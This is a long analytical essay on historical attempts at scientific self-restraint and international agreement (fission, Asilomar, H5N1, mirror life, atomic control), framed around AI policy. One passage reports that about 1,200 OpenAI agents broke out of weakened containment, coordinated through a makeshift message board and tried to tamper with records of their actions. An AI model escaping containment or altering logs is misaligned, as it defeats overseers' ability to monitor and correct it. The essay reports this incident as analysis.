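*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their institutions are in the United States, Canada and Britain. None is in China, though the authors thank a colleague for a Chinese translation.

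An "intelligence explosion" here means that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. AI systems would act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which would enlarge the research workforce again. But discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles.

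Even with fully automated research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, but it keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

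Those are large conditions, as Chan and colleagues largely acknowledge. The estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models. AI research also needs compute for experiments. If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. They also think productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to start an explosion. The argument for preparing anyway is that ordinary policymaking would be too slow once one began.

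They advise governments to consider collaborating internationally by sharing records of AI incidents, agreeing on how to report early warning signs, and negotiating agreements to prevent destabilising uses of very capable systems. Governments should also fund research into verification, because such agreements would be hard to trust without it. The group also suggests that countries make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. It warns that a government could misuse its powers to slow every company except a favourite.

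Hinton and Bengio had supported a much stronger demand 11 months earlier. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, quoted by CyberScoop, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, along with strong public support. Nobody has agreed how to measure that scientific consensus. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, former White House officials from opposing parties. The September paper doesn't recommend a ban, but it asks policymakers to consider limits on how quickly AI capabilities may grow, and senior people at two leading developers put their names to it.

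### The October letter on containment

The letter of 13 October 2026 goes further than the July one on a narrower subject, models capable of cyberattacks. Its signatories asked organisations that develop or test these models to adopt strict containment straight away, with independent oversight, while governments work on formal rules. Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that the signatories said voluntary commitments by the industry were not enough, a fairly direct criticism of September's White House accord.

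The international body they proposed would set containment standards and register serious failures. It would not need to decide how likely human extinction is or take control of anyone's chips. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who signed the letter, said that its drafters had talked to people in both AI and computer security. Security engineers can object to software that escapes from a test environment whatever they think about superintelligence.

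The 463 signatories came from 34 countries, a much wider spread than in July, though still uneven. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, counts nearly 70 Canadians, about 15 per cent of the total. Canada's AI research community is strong, but it doesn't make up 15 per cent of the world's AI researchers. The most likely explanation is that the letter circulated among the signatories' contacts, as open letters usually do.

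### What surveys asked researchers

Surveys at least start with a list of people who did not select themselves. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) invited 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They ran the survey in autumn 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and 524 people (17 per cent) replied.

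The surveyed researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. They reported high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. These answers offer only limited encouragement to supporters of a joint laboratory or an inspectorate, because a researcher may trust the United Nations to mean well without wanting it to inspect their own laboratory. Low trust in Chinese companies is also an obstacle to these institutions if those companies would have to be members. Any of the results might have been different if the 2,506 people who did not reply had done so.

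*Visions, Values, Voices*, a larger survey published by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London in 2025, drew on answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. A little over half thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, a far larger share than among the British public. Governments should therefore be careful about assuming that alarmed letters represent the whole field. The optimists may still support collaboration, since somebody who expects great benefits from AI may want other countries to share them.

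Small changes in the wording of a question can substantially change survey results. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, with a response rate of about 15 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The same survey asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. If the field still thought that way in 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would have found about as many opponents as supporters of an actual slowdown. But the question did not mention international agreements, and respondents answered it nearly three years before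 the Hugging Face breach, so some who wanted faster progress may have changed their minds since.

None of these results shows what Chinese and Western researchers would accept from each other. Finding out would require asking representative samples of both groups about the same specific proposals, such as a shared incident register or a limit on training runs that foreign inspectors could check. Chinese researchers might need strong guarantees of anonymity to answer candidly, and so might employees of American companies.

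### The quarrel over apocalyptic language

Coxon's resignation brought a long-standing argument among researchers to public attention. Many of them estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports figures of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more. These numbers are personal judgements rather than experimental results, and two researchers who have read the same evidence can give very different ones.

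Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI objected to the tone of the debate on 21 September. Joelle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should work out what they do and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people talked as if AI risk meant either killer robots or nothing much. She said that the truth was more nuanced and that people were turning the debate into ideology.

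Barral's employer has a commercial interest in keeping the public calm. However, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and has signed many of the letters that warn most strongly about AI, said much the same thing at the event. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which is where they disagree. He added that if one side shouts, the other can shout just as loudly. He called for a rational, worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

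A panel is a good place for that discussion because its members have to answer one another's objections before they publish together. It can't show what most researchers think, but its members can agree on which facts are settled and which are guesses, and governments probably need that more than an average of everyone's guesses.

### LeCun and the difference between risk and collaboration

LeCun has made the best-known objection to the alarm over the incidents of 2026. He argues that if they were engineering failures, the remedy is better engineering, and they provide little evidence that AI threatens humanity's existence. A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had reduced some of the safeguards for its tests and then missed warnings that its agents were breaking out.

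Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents separate tasks, but the agents set up a makeshift message board, worked together and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Stronger containment would have kept the agents inside, but weak containment does not explain why they tried to hide what they had done. The incidents still fall well short of showing that future systems will permanently escape human control, so they cannot settle the disagreement on their own.

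LeCun also supports collaboration, despite his view of the risk. In December 2024 he told the UN Security Council that countries should help to train a free and open AI model together, using data and supercomputers from different regions. He wanted governments to ensure that their rules did not obstruct such models. His plan for sharing AI resources is more ambitious than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*. He did not sign the October letter, but his view of the risk is consistent with at least one of its requests, since engineers in other fields routinely learn from shared records of failure.

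Conversely, people who take extreme risks seriously can be wary of sharing. Amodei signed the July letter, but his company, Anthropic, did not join a statement supporting open-weight models that appeared shortly before the letter. Anthropic published its own position three days after that statement. According to Willison, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones and that criminals could use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

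The disagreement over risk therefore matters most for collaboration that involves releasing or withholding models. LeCun would object to an agreement that restricted open models, and Amodei would object to one that gave everybody the most capable models. A shared register of containment failures would require much less compromise from either man. Companies would have to admit their mistakes to competitors and foreign governments, but they wouldn't have to hand over model weights or first agree on the odds of extinction.

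## Whether researchers have restrained dangerous work before

Holding back dangerous work is harder for a scientist than signing a letter, because it means postponing an experiment or withholding a result that might have made someone's career. Physicists and biologists have tried it several times since 1939, and AI researchers have made at least two public attempts. Some of these efforts lasted months or years, while others failed within weeks.

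Five things help explain the difference: how many groups could do the work, what they gave up by holding back, whether anyone could detect a violation, how much money was at stake, and who enforced the rule in the end.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on them. His concern was unusual, since Badash (1986) found that the discovery prompted relatively little moral reflection. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the proposal with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi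 thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to do the same experiments. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembers saying that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. In the letter itself, he wrote more tentatively that perhaps physicists should take steps, and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

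Szilard's second attempt nearly succeeded. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and Fermi, who still disliked secrecy, accepted the majority's wish. The Columbia group asked its journal, the *Physical Review*, to delay its papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

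The French refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, the French might lose the credit and then the money for their work on nuclear power. A mistaken news report that the Washington group had already made the discovery also convinced them that the secret was out. That group had actually seen a different and harmless kind of neutron. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

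Joliot's group thought laboratories everywhere were racing them, but Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. If the group had known this, the pact might have seemed workable to them, though Joliot would still have objected to secrecy on principle.

Withholding took hold in the United States a year later, at first one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the figure secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German scientists later got the measurement for carbon wrong, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

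In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without realising its relevance to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position on the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to ask journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee. The committee would hold back the sensitive ones and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled what was published on fission in America. The government took no part, and an admiral had earlier told the physicists to arrange any censorship themselves.

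Breit's plan was much like Weisskopf's, so the main differences between the two attempts were probably the war and the backing of a recognised body. France was collapsing at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The physicists hid results from Germany but continued the research, which led to the atomic bomb. The episode is a precedent for withholding dangerous results, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-2, but a poor one for stopping dangerous work. It also divided scientists by nation, which supporters of international collaboration on AI want to avoid.

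### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Several scientists feared that bacteria carrying its DNA might escape and give people cancer, and Berg recalled choosing to defer his experiments. The worry was international from early on. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that in 1971 about 80 people at a summer school in Sicily argued until midnight about the hazards and promise of genetic engineering.

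On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains. The first gave bacteria resistance genes of a type they did not already have. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into bacteria. The letter asked only that scientists not "lightly" undertake experiments that joined other animal DNA to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed gene cloning, also signed.

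Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach is known.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next. The dangers were unknown, and the French participant Philippe Kourilsky, quoted in *Trust in Science*, asked how anyone could find out about them "without experimenting".

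The participants chose containment, meaning barriers that keep an organism inside the laboratory. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Moving DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. Work with genes from animal viruses needed a more secure laboratory, as well as bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive or spread outside it. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scientists could raise or lower an experiment's containment level as evidence came in.

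The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them risked losing its grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. The NIH relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s, as experiments did not produce the feared harms.

### What the Asilomar meeting left out

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in its specific rules. Many people still treat that approach as a model, but its critics object that the scientists defined the problem to suit themselves. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Most participants were scientists, and many of them wanted the research to resume. Senator Edward Kennedy complained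 afterwards that the scientists had made public policy in private.

The meeting was not entirely private, as 16 journalists attended, according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. The narrow agenda also allowed the participants to reach agreement in a few days, which a debate on the ethics of altering human beings would probably have prevented. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, describe the conference as the start of an exceptional era for public discussion of science policy, and credit the scientists' openness with helping to prevent restrictive laws. A critic could fairly answer that preventing such laws is part of the complaint, because elected politicians might have wanted to pass them.

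Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an unusual city, but events there suggest that the public could have taken a larger part. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of non-specialist residents studied the matter. After several months the panel recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond those the NIH required.

### Bird flu in 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. Supporters hoped it would show which natural mutations to watch for, but critics feared that the new viruses might escape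 or that someone might copy them.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible, which they extended to about a year. An American advisory board had first wanted the two papers published without key details, but it changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both appeared in full in 2012. Unlike the physicists in 1940, who withheld results but kept experimenting, the flu researchers paused new experiments while their existing results were published.

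This pause was fairly easy to keep. Only a few secure laboratories could do the research, most of their leaders had signed, and they depended on public funders. Governments made the lasting rules. The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function work in October 2014, allowed it again under review in December 2017 and issued a broader policy in 2024. But some of these rules applied only to federally funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

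The latest version, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is much stricter. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or to infect new species. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group, Wain-Hobson (2026) reads this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Scientists must declare in writing whether the policy covers their proposals, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Anyone who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover private laboratories without federal money, and according to the policy, stopping them would take a new law.

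Some microbiologists think the government has gone too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as warning that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In 2012 the researchers decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again, but by 2026 they had lost much of that choice.

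### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, made it cheap to cut DNA at a chosen point. If a doctor edits an embryo, the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. The Asilomar conference had left such edits out of its discussions. In 2015 several groups of scientists called for restraint, and an international summit in Washington that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The summit set up no way to detect or punish a breach.

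In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several researchers abroad about his plans. Some advised him against it, but none made the plans public. The experiment became public only after the twins were born, when journalists found his clinical trial and he made his announcement. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

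Restraint is hard to maintain when many groups could break it, just as six AI laboratories are more likely than one to cause an accident. If each group independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping to a rule, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 95 per cent for five groups but only about 5 per cent for 300. Hundreds of laboratories and fertility clinics could probably have tried what He Jiankui did, and restraint failed when one of them did.

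The norm survived. A Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019 but has not reported carrying them out, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries called for a formal moratorium, in which governments would promise not to allow the practice for a fixed period. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be safe.

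### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a small population could spread widely and cause irreversible damage. Nobody has made such a bacterium, so the danger is a prediction from known biology.

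In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once considered making such organisms a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. They estimated that the ability to make them was at least a decade away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, they called for a moratorium and a public dialogue on whether or how to pursue related research.

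The scientists had the advantage of acting early. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that the scientists did not believe anyone was trying to create mirror bacteria, so the moratorium would have required very few people to give up their current work. But Kalra and colleagues point out that some laboratories have said they aim to build a working mirror cell, and think some scientists may still try, perhaps because they don't accept the warnings or believe they can control the risks.

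It is harder to decide where to set limits on research that stops short of making a mirror organism. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs, but tools that make them more cheaply could also help someone to build a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a September 2025 article in *Nature* by Ting Zhu on whether scientists should stop research on mirror-image molecular biology altogether. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts.

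Funders and governments have begun to turn the warning into rules. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 adds mirror organisms to the policy's funding ban. The Carnegie Endowment sees an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards stronger government action.

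The same American policy may make international restraint harder. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States engage China above all, through open scientific collaboration and shared assessments of the risk. But the policy prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it gives China as an example. The two governments could still hold talks, and the policy says it does not prohibit international collaboration, but American scientists would struggle to pay for joint safety research in a Chinese laboratory.

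It is too early to call the mirror life effort a success, because nobody has yet been able to break the rule. But the effort does show that scientists can win support from funders and a large government in less than two years when there is no industry to restrain.

### AI's attempts in 2017 and 2023

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and other thinkers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. They produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. The principles included cooperation between development teams, so that they would not cut corners on safety, and strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed them, including Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Amodei.

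The AI principles were much less specific than the 1975 guidelines, though the choice of venue invited comparison. The 1975 guidelines specified which kind of laboratory a given experiment needed, while the AI principles did not define cutting corners, identify which experiments should wait or assign anyone to check. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but created no penalty for ignoring them. It would be hard to prove that any developer later broke them, because they were too general to rule out much. Their signatories went on to run competing companies while holding very different views of the risk.

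The institute's second attempt was much more specific. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Bengio, Russell and Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

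None of the leading developers announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and later claimed that the largest version was better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up.

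The letter still brought the idea of a pause into public debate. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed to this, since ChatGPT's popularity had already made politicians take notice of AI.

Its central request had serious practical weaknesses. Developers had no agreed way to tell in advance whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter could have set a limit on training compute instead, but OpenAI had not said how much compute GPT-4 took. Outsiders could not see what was happening inside the data centres, so any company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors, much as Joliot would have had to trust physicists he hardly knew. Some AI companies did pause training in 2026, but after problems with their own systems rather than in response to a letter.

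### The cases compared

The table gives rough judgements. For mirror life, they describe the situation in late 2026.

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Cost of restraint | Could others see a violation? | Money at stake | Who enforced the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | Very few at first | Credit and future research funds | Yes, once a paper appeared | Hopes of nuclear power | Journal editors and Breit's committee, then the wartime government |
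| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A growing number of laboratories | Several months' delay, then the cost of containment | Seldom, without inspections | Small, but growing quickly | The NIH, through its grants |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | A few secure laboratories | About a year's delay | Probably, when someone tried to publish | Little | Researchers at first, then public funders |
| Heritable genome editing | Probably hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Fame and possible treatments | Often not until a birth | Modest, but growing | National law, after the breach |
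| Mirror life | None yet | Little for organisms, more for useful molecules | With difficulty | Little for organisms, possibly a lot for drugs | Some funders so far |
| AI principles, 2017 | Many, depending on the principle | Unclear | No, because the terms were vague | Large | Nobody |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | A handful of companies | Six months of a commercial lead | Not reliably | Many billions of dollars | Nobody |

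Whether researchers pause depends on more than the number of groups that could break the pause. Few laboratories could have broken the flu pause, and few companies could have broken the AI pause proposed in 2023, but only the flu researchers stopped. Their competitors were also stopping, their funders supported the pause, and they had much less money to lose than the AI companies.

### Whether Asilomar succeeded because commerce was small

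A common explanation for Asilomar's success is that biotechnology was hardly an industry yet and public funders could punish anyone who broke the rules. If so, AI researchers cannot expect to repeat that success, because private companies pay for most frontier training.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, in April 1976, more than a year after the meeting. Few biologists before then had shares or a salary that depended on moving fast, although there was already some commercial interest. Cobb notes that company representatives attended Asilomar and that researchers already hoped to make insulin in bacteria. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium.

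The power of funders explains the 1976 guidelines better than the 1974 moratorium, which carried no penalties. Scientists probably accepted the moratorium partly because it was short, covered a limited set of experiments and would lead to a conference where they could argue for lifting it. They also had a selfish reason to be careful, since laboratory workers would have been the first to be infected by anything dangerous. These reasons are separate from the small size of the industry and the power of funders.

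Restraint became harder as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the incident still came before a Senate committee. The NIH relaxed its guidelines soon afterwards, partly because of commercial pressure and partly because of growing evidence that the original fears were exaggerated. The Asilomar rules therefore never had to keep a large industry from doing work that was still clearly dangerous.

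The other cases only partly fit the explanation. Low commercial stakes seem to make restraint easier, but they do not guarantee it. The flu pause held in a field with little commerce and strong public funders, while the AI pause failed in a field with a great deal of commerce and no funder able to stop the work. But the fission pact of 1939 failed before there was any nuclear industry, because Joliot's group cared about credit, future funds and openness. He Jiankui also went ahead even though the state could punish him, which it later did.

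Seven well-known cases are too few to separate these causes properly. They are also a biased sample, because experiments that researchers quietly decided against leave little record. Even so, when restraint lasted, someone with power over the researchers, such as a journal editor, a funder or a court, nearly always eventually supported it. Frontier AI companies don't need research grants, so their closest equivalent to a funder is whoever supplies their chips, electricity and capital. Those suppliers mostly profit when the companies train more.

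## Whether scientists have brought rival governments to agreement before

No funder or court has power over AI developers in both the United States and China, so shared limits would require the two governments to agree. Since 1944, scientists have tried to get rival governments to agree on atomic bombs, missile defences, nuclear tests, the climate and the ozone layer. In most of these cases governments signed an agreement, but they may have had their own reasons for doing so, and campaigners tend to overestimate their influence.

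### The atomic scientists' movement

Niels Bohr was one of the first scientists to try. In 1944, while the bomb was still secret, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it and start talks on international control. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

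Many more scientists joined in after Hiroshima. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Scientists from the wartime bomb project objected. They wanted civilian control, freedom to publish and an international system for controlling atomic weapons. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the four main laboratories sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that provided for civilian control, and it became law in 1946.

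The scientists very probably made the difference here. They were the bill's organised opponents, and the president changed his mind within two months of its introduction. FAS's *Our History* also says that the federation they founded that November was "instrumental" in passing the McMahon Act. This is the federation's own account, but the timing supports it.

But the victory did little for international control. After news of a Soviet spy ring, Congress tightened the Act's secrecy provisions so much that the United States could no longer share atomic know-how even with Britain, its wartime partner. The campaign also took up the scientists' time. According to a historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, in 1946 they put far more thought into civilian control at home than into the American plans for international control.

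### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Scientists wrote most of the first detailed American plan. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee consulted a group led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then drafted much of the report, which was ready in March.

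The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly helping to make a bomb. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work itself. Any national plant doing that work would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Countries could still run power reactors on fuel from the authority.

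The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. The United States would hand over its own bombs, materials and plants in stages.

The plan had a serious technical flaw because it relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing fuel with another form of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical. The report also left out penalties because its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

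Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept much of Oppenheimer's scheme but made three important changes. Violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The authority would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Mining and refining would stay mostly in private hands.

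The scientists disliked the appointment but had no effective response. They had influence while officials needed someone to explain the technology, but lost much of it once the president chose a negotiator who did not want their advice.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could be sure that nobody else was building any.

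The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet atomic work had progressed, and they didn't know how much uranium the Soviets had. He said the United States was asking to see both cards before it decided whether to keep playing.

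Inspection was a separate problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned a great deal about Soviet military weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

It is doubtful whether Stalin wanted an agreement. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and knew that Truman would not give up America's. The American government wasn't very committed either. By the middle of 1946 it had lost hope in international control and kept negotiating for propaganda. Many officials valued the bomb as a diplomatic weapon and expected America to be the only country with one for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

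The cables contain one sign that a scientist changed a government's position. On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to two of Stalin's closest colleagues that their stance was weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Sixteen days later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. The Wilson Center presumes that these events were connected. But the change was only in what the Soviet government said in New York, and the bomb programme went on as before.

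In December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, and they never took effect. The lopsided vote also suggests why Moscow insisted on keeping the veto, since it could expect to lose almost any vote without it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would probably not have helped, and that agreement would have needed something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945. Still, the scientists helped persuade the only country with the bomb to offer, at least on paper, to give it up.

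### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers published a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race and calling on scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union, one from China and the rest from Japan, Britain, France and elsewhere. Szilard and Weisskopf, who had failed to arrange secrecy in 1939, were there. Like the AI dialogues, the conferences were unofficial.

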